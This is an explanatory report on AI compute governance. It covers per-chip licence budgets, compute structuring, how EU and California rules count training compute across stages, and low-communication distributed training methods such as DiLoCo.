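# Per-chip compute budgets and training runs spread across many licensed chips

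## Per-chip budgets and the total they do not show

A per-chip compute budget caps the number of calculations an AI chip may perform before its owner must renew the chip's licence. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such budgets because training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the chips that perform them are expensive physical objects that a regulator can count and track. But developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together, and a regulator cannot tell from a cap on each chip whether the chips are all training the same model or a thousand different ones.

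Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s means operations per second. A training run is all the computation that goes into producing one set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns from its data, though which computation counts is a legal question with several answers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb for today's language models of six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

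Governments have attached rules to such totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training compute a rough proxy for capability. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. However, regulators rely on the developer's own figure, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking it in the EU, the US or the UK.

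### Why several parties would hold the keys

Some researchers would like a threshold to trigger a decision as well as a report. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, sketches a scheme in which chips would process a very large training run only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. These parties could include government regulators, independent auditors and perhaps an international body. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. In both cases a single actor could do huge harm to everyone else through error or malice, and requiring more signatures makes it harder to act alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues more broadly that because no organisation controls the whole chain from model to chips to deployment, several partly independent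 centres should each have some means of control and watch the others.

Sastry and colleagues also give the main objection, which is serious. A veto shifts power from the developer to the veto-holder, who can then block beneficial research. The signatories also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the developer has commercial reasons to tell them little. Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative, with no prototype and no agreed procedure for when a signatory fails to respond.

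Much of the objection loses its force if the scheme covers only a handful of runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that few actors work at the frontier, so a regime can concentrate on them and spare startups and academic researchers. A university lab should not need the consent of three governments to train a protein model. But exempting small runs requires someone to be able to tell them from frontier-scale ones, and the lock would sit on each chip, while the signatories want to make decisions about whole runs.

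### A licence for a limited amount of work

In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues set out the per-chip budget, which they called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describe three components. The licence is a small digital file that permits a stated amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work. A throttle slows or stops the chip if it has used up the licensed amount and no new licence has arrived. In the RAND version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its computing performance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also proposed renewable operating licences for chips, and compared them with the product keys that unlock commercial software. Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand service, where customers buy licences to switch on features of processors in their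 possession.

Several checks stop an owner from forging a licence or reusing it. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, so a forged licence fails. Each new licence has a higher serial number than the last, so an old one does not work twice. Each licence also specifies the device ID fixed in its chip's hardware, so it does not work on any other chip.

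There is less agreement on what the meter should count. Candidates include arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory, data sent to other chips, and clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. James Petrie, who has designed several of these schemes, favours clock cycles because they are easy to track, hard to tamper with and a fair guide to the number of operations. A chip waiting for data still uses up cycles, so a budget in cycles caps the number of operations but does not determine it exactly.

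*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most concrete version of the idea. Thousands of tiny circuits are spread across the chip, and each stores a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence, and falls by one with every authorised operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit halts logic that the chip needs to work. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie also suggests that a quorum of independent parties should jointly hold the signing keys, which could extend multi-party authorisation to individual chips.

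Nobody has built a per-chip budget mechanism to the standard a regulator would need. The H100 has counters for operations, link traffic and power, but its makers added them for debugging, and Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Published estimates are that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The rest of this section assumes that the counters are accurate and the chip identities genuine, because even then per-chip budgets would not show the total compute of a training run spread across many chips.

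Per-chip budgets do not show a training run's total compute because Kulp and colleagues designed them for another purpose. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), though hostile to the idea, fairly describes the aim as stopping unauthorised users from getting any use out of chips they obtained illicitly. A count on each chip is enough for that. If smugglers divert a crate of chips, the licences run out and the chips become nearly worthless, whatever they were computing. Finding out whether a training run has passed 10^26 FLOP requires adding up the compute from every chip used in the run, and the licence does not identify which chips those are.

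### How chips come to share one run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and a second calculation determines which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The full list of these adjustments is the gradient.

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. In ordinary data-parallel training, the replicas add their gradients together at every step, an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same update, so they all begin the next step with identical weights. These gradients are large, about 810 gigabytes each for a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes per number.

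A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so developers also split up the model. In pipeline parallelism, each chip takes a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. Developers feed the batch through in small pieces so that the later chips do not sit idle. In tensor parallelism, several chips each compute part of a single layer and merge the parts in every forward and backward pass, which requires faster links than the other methods. Expert parallelism suits models built from many specialised sub-networks, or experts, where each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, and the tokens move between chips to reach them. Large runs combine these methods, typically with tensor parallelism inside a server and data parallelism between large groups of servers.

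This traffic has tended to keep large runs in one place. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model-training project that rented from several cloud companies, describes the number of connected machines available at a single location as the binding constraint, and treats capacity spread across several regions as no substitute. That constraint is loosening, partly through methods such as DiLoCo, in which copies of the model train separately for many steps before exchanging updates.

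Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one coordinator trains one model on chips at several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. Developers usually do this because the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and a single site with that much power is hard to find. In decentralised training, many independent contributors train one model on hardware that no single party owns. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights trained on contributors' chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. The motive for decentralised training is often to build a counterweight to the big technology companies.

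Training across one company's data centres and decentralised training rely on the same algorithms, but for a licensing regime they differ in who holds the licences. A company that trains across five data centres knows its own total, even if the regulator does not. In a decentralised run, thousands of owners could each hold a valid licence for a few chips without any of them coming near a threshold. In practice, such runs tend to keep some central control. *Agora* (2026), a system for pretraining among contributors who do not trust one another, has no leader during training, but every newcomer must pass through a single service that screens machines and manages the size of the pool. The operator of that service has a fair idea of how large the run is.

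### Identical records from different runs

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 × 10^12 operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so take 40% of that rate as the realistic figure. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, which gives:

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 97,500 chip-months, which could be 97,500 chips for one month or 32,500 chips for three. A single chip would need roughly 8,100 years, so no chip gets near a threshold by itself.

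*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the same 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 180,000 chip-months, about twice the earlier estimate. Its lower utilisation, 34%, explains only a little of the difference; the rest implies a slower chip, at about 630 teraFLOP/s. The difference does not affect the comparison that follows.

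Suppose each chip has a monthly licence for slightly more than 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, just enough for steady work, and consider two ways of using 100,000 of these chips.

| | One run on 100,000 chips | 1,000 runs on 100 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per chip in 30 days | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Chips over their budget | None | None |
| Total for the largest run | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
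| Over a 10^26 threshold? | Yes, just | No, by a factor of about 1,000 |

The licence issuer receives the same 100,000 records whether they come from one of the largest training runs that any regulator has tried to define or from a month of heavy use by a thousand small teams.

Metering more quantities may not fix the scheme. A count of the data each chip sends to its neighbours would show that it works with other chips, but not which ones, and little about how many. In a ring all-reduce, a common way of combining gradients, each chip sends about twice the size of the gradient whether the ring has a hundred members or a hundred thousand.

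Adding up all the records gives the regulator an upper limit on the size of any training run done only on one owner's chips. If all of those chips together did less than 10^26 FLOP, then no run of that size took place on them alone. A higher total doesn't show whether such a run took place. Heim and colleagues describe a customer's total as a budget that the customer can use for one large run, for many small ones, or for serving a finished model to users. A cloud company with a million H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP every three days while its customers did thousands of unrelated things. Early writing on chip registries raised the same problem. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine pointed out that even a regulator who knows an actor owns many chips still needs a way to tell whether they serve a single training run or many smaller projects.

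### Why a lower cap does not help

If per-chip budgets allow too large a training run, the regulator can lower them. If N chips could join one run and each may perform at most B operations during it, the run's total cannot exceed N × B. To keep that total below a threshold T, the regulator must set B below T/N.

For a million chips and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the per-chip budget B is 10^20 FLOP. An H100 would use up this budget in about 2.9 days. The budget has to last for the whole run, because a new licence every month would raise the compute ceiling every month. Over a three-month run, each chip could work for about one day per month. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, each chip could work for seven hours in total.

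The issuer also cannot assume a smaller N, because N has to count every chip that might join a training run, whoever owns it. That number grows with each shipment from the factory, so the per-chip cap would have to keep falling.

A per-chip cap low enough to catch the largest runs would shut down small users first. A university group with 100 chips would have to stop at 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, because a million other chips might together reach it. This conflicts with the case for requiring several signatures on the largest runs, which rested on leaving small users alone.

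### A limit on clusters is a different limit

The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the rate at which each works and the time it runs. A per-chip budget covers only the rate and the time. People sometimes treat it as a limit on the size of a cluster, a group of linked machines that can work on one job, but a cluster rule covers the number of chips and their rate.

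Executive Order 14110 had separate reporting thresholds for training runs and clusters. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have fallen well below that threshold, but at 40% utilisation it would have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days. Every chip could have stayed within a monthly licence throughout the run. Conversely, a company might register a cluster of 200,000 chips, spend the next year answering chatbot queries on it, and never train anything large.

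Using both limits together comes closer to bounding a run's total compute, but only if the run stays inside one cluster and the licences do not renew indefinitely. Distributed training breaks the first condition. The simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predict that sites too small to fall under monitoring could together train past the proposed thresholds. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licensing. They are right about the licence's original purpose, since an unlicensed chip stops working wherever it is, but the licence does not measure a run's total compute even when the run stays inside one cluster.

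### Compute structuring

Banks have long dealt with a similar problem. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split $50,000 in cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Regulators call this structuring. Seferis and Fist use the term compute structuring for splitting or altering an AI workload so that no part of it triggers a rule that the whole would trigger. They distinguish between splitting a run into successive jobs, each continuing from the partly trained weights of the last; splitting it into parallel jobs across accounts or cloud providers; and disguising training as another kind of work.

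The analogy with structured bank deposits is good but incomplete. Once a bank knows that five deposits came from one person, the sum is the figure it has to report. Operations add up only when they go into the same weights. A customer who trains fifty unrelated small models in a month hasn't split up a large run to stay under a limit, however large the total bill. A regulator therefore needs to know which operations trained the same model, as well as who the customer is.

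Intent is also harder to infer than it is with cash deposits. People rarely have an innocent reason to break up a deposit, but a developer may spread a run over four sites because no single site has enough power. Under a rule that applies only to individual chips, nobody has to split the run deliberately, because data parallelism, which is normal engineering, has already divided it into 100,000 equal portions, each within its chip's limit.

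### From the chip to the run

A regulator who wants the run-level total has to find out which chips are working on the same run. One way is to look at the traffic between chips, since chips that share a run must exchange gradients or intermediate results. Heim and colleagues note that this traffic is a sign of a shared workload even when nobody can tell what the workload is. It becomes weaker evidence as training methods need less communication. Kulp's RAND report proposed restricting the links directly, by giving a "fixed set" of chips fast connections to one another and slow ones to everything else.

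Chips could also attach a signed receipt to the data they pass on. Every set of weights is produced from earlier weights by particular computations, so a verifier could follow the receipts and add up the operations behind a finished model without watching any cable. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a related way to prove that a forbidden run did not happen, which relies partly on proving which other runs did. If the declared runs account for all the chips' working time, the chips had no time for a hidden one. The accounts must be complete, though, and they would miss any work done on a chip outside the system.

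The remaining option is to identify who owns or rents the chips. Cloud providers already collect names, payment details and hours of use, and a know-your-customer duty like that of banks would require them to establish who is behind each account. If 100,000 chips across six providers are traced to one company, the regulator has an upper limit on that company's total compute and can ask the company how it was used. This works best when a single party is behind the run. In a decentralised run, even identifying every contributor would only give the regulator a very long list of people with a few chips each.

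## Which computation counts toward one training run

A regulator that could trace every chip to its owner and every job to its purpose would still need a rule for where one training run ends and the next begins. Developers build a leading model in stages: pre-training on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning on smaller and more selective data, then reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Other models may generate some of the data. The stages often run on different chips, months apart, and whether the total computation exceeds a threshold can depend on which stages the law counts.

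### The two rules in force

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. An explanatory recital in the AI Act extends this to work meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

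The Commission uses a narrower count for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, and a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

Providers can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their time in use, peak speed and utilisation, or by counting six operations per weight per token. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. Providers must make it before the large pre-training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. If the estimate is below that threshold, they must keep a running total for the rest of the model's life.

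Even an accurate chip counter would not reproduce this figure. The Commission counts operations equally at any numerical precision, but recent Nvidia chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A licence metered in clock cycles would therefore record about half as much use for the same legal total if the training ran in 8-bit rather than 16-bit. The Commission also excludes recomputation, in which a chip discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. A developer that recomputed everything would use about eight operations per weight per token instead of six, and the chip's counter would include all eight.

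Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment, covered in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

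The European Commission plans to review the 10^25 compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked for a change and tens of models were about to pass it.

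California's rule, in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is shorter. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the bill as the first US law on frontier AI safety, effective January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (AGORA is an archive of AI laws, unrelated to the training system Agora.) The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data, merged models or abandoned runs. The revoked Executive Order 14110 also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

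### Training resumed from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints routinely and can use one to resume training months later on different machines.

The European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and counts all later development by or for the same provider as part of the same model. Releasing the continued model under a new name does not reset the count. If a different company continues the training, it becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

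Under the one-third rule, the great majority of companies that adapt other people's models don't count as providers, but the rule can also exclude a company whose changes push a model past the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. The first company never reached the threshold, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, so by this criterion it is not a provider. The Commission could still act, because it calls the criterion indicative and can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

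SB 53 counts the original training run toward a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the law's threshold. Under that wording, a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably takes on no duties.

A chip's counter records the same operations whether training starts from random numbers or from a finished model. When a second job continues training a model from an earlier one, the two groups of chips never have to exchange data directly, because only a file of weights passes between the jobs. To count the total compute correctly, a regulator would have to link the two groups, which may have worked a year apart, through either a receipt attached to the weights or cloud providers' records of successive jobs.

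### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question.

Generation's share of the total depends on how many of the attempts the developer trains on. The rule of thumb's six operations per weight per token consist of two for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out the adjustments. Generation needs only the forward pass. If a developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%. If it trains on one token in ten, the share is 77%. Generation's share of chip time is higher still, because the model generates one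 token at a time and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory.

Neither jurisdiction has an explicit rule for these attempts. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, which on a plain reading includes the attempts as well as the updates, since the updates depend on them. The Commission's general rule also supports counting the attempts. Its guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score the attempts, but have no rule for the compute used to run those models. Under the narrower EU count, a provider could argue that only the updates should be included.

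A count of operations does not show whether chips are generating attempts for training or serving customers, and the same chips may do both on the same day. The chips that generate attempts need new weights only occasionally and return text and scores, so they can be far from the chips that update the model. Kryś and colleagues consider post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, particularly well suited to dispersed hardware, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats pre-training as the hardest phase to distribute. Contributors have already post-trained one reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, in a decentralised way. It seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. To calculate the total, the regulator would have to link the chips that generated attempts, scored them and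 updated the model, and then add those that trained the base model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data toward a training run, including those for data the developer rejects. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since it may be impossible to tell from other public text.

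Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "parent", usually a stronger one. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent, which can be a very large omission. Suppose Llama 3.1-405B writes a trillion tokens of private text for a student with 70 billion weights:

- Writing the text: 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student on it: 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

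Both figures count. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that trained the parent, about 31 times as much as the two together, does not.

There is a good practical case for leaving a parent model's compute out of its student's total. If students inherited their parents' totals, every small model distilled from a frontier model would immediately pass the threshold, and so would its own students. The drawback is that much of a student's ability can come from compute that its total leaves out. The treatment is also uneven, because a developer that starts a student from some of the parent's weights has to count the compute used to train them. SB 53 has no rule for either case, and a developer could reasonably read "the original training run" as excluding the compute used to generate the student's training data.

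Hardware counters are of little help in deciding which operations count. In the EU, that depends on whether anyone published the output and whether a developer later trained on it, which are settled only after the chip has done the work. A developer that buys unpublished data generated by another company's model would also have to estimate how many operations generated it, without access to the chips and possibly without knowing the model's size. The regulator would need to link the chips that generated the data to the chips that trained on it, with only the dataset connecting them.

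### Experts trained apart and merged

In 2024, researchers at Meta published Branch-Train-MiX, a method for combining separately trained models. They made several copies of a starting model, trained each on a different subject, such as mathematics or code, and then combined the copies as experts inside one model. Finally, they used joint training to set which experts the model uses for each token. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, omits the joint training, so organisations can each train an expert on their own private data and merge the results.

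The Commission counts the compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model. If a starting model is trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and eight copies of it each receive another 10^24, each copy has a total of 5 × 10^24, but the merged model has 1.2 × 10^25 before any joint training. Adding up the eight copies' totals would give 4 × 10^25, because it would count the starting model eight times. The guidelines don't address this double counting, though the natural reading is to count the starting model once. In California, merging might qualify as a material modification, but it is unclear which of the eight copies would be the "preceding foundation model".

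Merging takes almost no computation, but it brings the total over the threshold. Until then, the eight groups of chips do not need to communicate, and their counters show eight medium-sized jobs. A regulator would have to link all eight groups and the chips that trained the starting model. Unless the developer had declared the plan, the regulator might have no grounds to do this until the merged model appeared.

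### Failed and exploratory runs

Developers run many experiments before a large training run, and some large runs fail. The European Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training methods. It also excludes failed experiments with synthetic data and purely diagnostic work such as evaluations. SB 53 has no provision on this, but the compute spent on an abandoned model did not train the finished one.

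A developer might train five versions of a model and release the best. If the versions are like the 100 samples, all five count, because the developer needed them in order to choose. If they are like exploratory research, only the released version counts, because the other four were experiments. The guidelines do not settle which comparison applies, and the answer can change the total by a factor of five.

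A chip's counter records a failed run the same way as a successful one, because the difference lies in what the developer decides afterwards. A regulator who adds up the counters will therefore get too high a figure, and has to work out which chips to leave out. Developers have an incentive to call work exploratory so that it is not counted. To check this claim, the regulator would need to know whether any weights or data from the discarded run went into the final model.

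### An illustrative total on three fleets

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A developer wants to train a model with 500 billion weights. Fleet B first runs an older model of the same size to generate 20 trillion tokens of private text, of which the developer keeps 4 trillion. Fleet A then pre-trains the new model on 20 trillion tokens, including those 4 trillion. Finally, Fleet C runs the reinforcement learning, in which the new model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on 5 trillion of them.

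The narrow rule counts only the passes that update the weights. The broad rule, which is close to the Commission's cumulative count, also counts the computation used to generate all the text.

| Work | Narrow rule (FLOP) | Broad rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A: pre-training | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Fleet B: writing synthetic data | Not counted | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Fleet C: generating attempts | Not counted | 2.0 × 10^25 |
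| Fleet C: updating the weights | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Over 10^26? | No | Yes |

Perhaps the most natural reading of SB 53 counts the attempts but not the synthetic data, which gives 9.5 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. The choice would make no difference in the EU, because all of these totals are far above its threshold of 10^25.

No single fleet passes 10^26. Under the narrow rule, the regulator has to link Fleet A with Fleet C. Under the broad rule, it must also find Fleet B, which finished its work before the training began and supplied only text.

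Measuring chip time instead of operations changes the comparison again. Suppose all three fleets use H100s, which reach 40% of their rated speed in training but only 10% when generating text. Pre-training then takes about 58,500 chip-months, while generation on Fleets B and C takes about 156,000, although it involves only two-thirds as many operations. Generation would use four times as much of a clock-cycle budget per operation as pre-training, so the licences the developer used up would be a poor guide to either total.

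### Rules that outsiders can check

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complex the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

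A broad count is probably a better guide to capability than a narrow one because it includes more of the work that went into the model. But it is harder to verify, since it depends on facts that perhaps only the developer knows, such as which samples it rejected and which datasets it kept private.

Another option is to set a separate limit for each phase of training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. With separate limits, a regulator could check a fine-tuning job without reconstructing the history of the base model. The regulator would still need a rule for when multiple fine-tuning jobs count as one, because a developer could run several in succession on the same weights, each below the limit.

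## Training methods that need little communication

A regulator has to find the chips that did the training, whichever stages of it a rule counts. In ordinary data-parallel training, the traffic between chips is easy to notice, and for a large model it can reach hundreds of gigabits per second. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that cut this traffic by a factor of between about thirty and a few thousand while producing models of roughly similar quality. With these methods, replicas can exchange data over ordinary internet connections instead of specialised cables.

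### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Most training methods are based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a short way against the gradient after every batch. In local SGD, each replica of the model takes many steps on its own share of the data without communicating, then the replicas average their weights and continue from the average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1993 and lists several later reinventions. The best known is federated averaging, from 2017, which trains a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices.

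Plain averaging turned out to work poorly for language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, fixed this at Google DeepMind by adding a second optimiser. One round of their method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, goes as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own data, with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.
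3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The replicas average these differences.
5. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights, and every replica copies the result.

Write θ for the shared weights at the start of the round, θ_m for the weights of replica m after its H steps, and M for the number of replicas. Then:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

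θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The outer optimiser treats Δ as a gradient. It uses Nesterov momentum, which adds in part of the earlier updates, so movement in a consistent direction builds up. Suppose one weight starts the round at 0.50 and four replicas finish with 0.46, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.46. The average difference is 0.04, so local SGD would set the weight to 0.46. If earlier rounds had also pushed the weight down, DiLoCo would move it further, perhaps to 0.44.

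With H = 1 and plain SGD in both places, the method is ordinary data-parallel training. If the replicas synchronise only once, at the end, it amounts to merging separately trained models, similar to the merged experts in the previous section. There is no natural point on this scale where one training run becomes several, so a regulator who wanted to treat the two differently would have to choose a cutoff for H.

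In the main 2023 experiment, eight replicas trained a model with 150 million weights and synchronised every 500 steps. They reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Data-parallel training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. A third run did the same work in sequence and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. These models were tiny, though, and the replicas began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

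### What the later versions change

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. Every H steps, all the replicas stop and exchange the whole model at once, so they still need a fast link, which sits idle between exchanges. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) split the model into fragments of a few layers each, synchronised the fragments in turn, and let the replicas keep training while a fragment was in transit. They also sent each number in the differences with 4 bits, with no measurable loss of quality.

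The test of the combination used a model with a billion weights, two replicas and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, the model had the same loss (the error that training minimises) as with data-parallel training. The replicas had exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, about 400 times less. Setting H to 100 reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and the 4-bit numbers reduced it by another factor of four.

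SparseLoCo compresses the changes much more, to about 0.22 bits per weight (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each change's value and 12 for its position. Each replica stores whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction therefore get sent eventually.

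Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146 times, which implies a comparison with 32-bit numbers. Compared with the 16-bit numbers common in training, the compression is about 73 times, still far more than the 4-bit method achieves. Google's researchers had found that dropping small values hurt quality and that 2-bit numbers raised the loss by 32%. Error feedback is probably why SparseLoCo can drop small values and use 2-bit numbers without similar harm.

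In all of the earlier methods, one slow or broken replica holds up the rest at the next synchronisation. The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes this wait. Each replica trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the program collects it from whichever replicas are ready, even if only one is. It allows a short grace period for others to join, gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text, and sends the updated fragment back. A crashed replica copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

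Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to cope with hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a system, data-parallel training that could continue without the failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas. Google's announcement (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for a system that stops at every failure. It matters more to a regulator that the replicas no longer have to be synchronized. They can run at different speeds, use different generations of chip, and join or leave during the run.

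### How much data a replica sends

A simple formula gives the average traffic between replicas:

traffic per replica ≈ (2 × N × b) / (c × H × t)

Here N is the number of weights, b is the bytes per weight, c is the compression factor, H is the synchronisation interval and t is the time per training step in seconds. The 2 comes from the all-reduce, in which each replica sends roughly one model's worth of data to compute the sums and another to distribute the results. Charles and colleagues use the exact factor, 2 × (1 − 1/M) for M replicas. Two replicas therefore exchange half as much data as the formula gives, and eight exchange 12.5% less.

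Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, and each training step takes 10 seconds. One full exchange is 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes, or 280 gigabytes.

| Method | Average traffic per replica, each way |
|---|---|
| Synchronisation at every step | 224 Gbit/s |
| H = 30 | 7.5 Gbit/s |
| H = 30, 4-bit updates | 1.9 Gbit/s |
| H = 30, SparseLoCo's compression | 0.1 Gbit/s |

The last row needs a correction because SparseLoCo has each replica upload its own compressed update once and download the other replicas' updates, instead of using an all-reduce. Each replica would send about 0.05 Gbit/s, half the figure in the table, and receive 0.05 Gbit/s from every other replica. With 20 replicas, each one's download would come to nearly 1 Gbit/s, and adding more replicas would increase it further.

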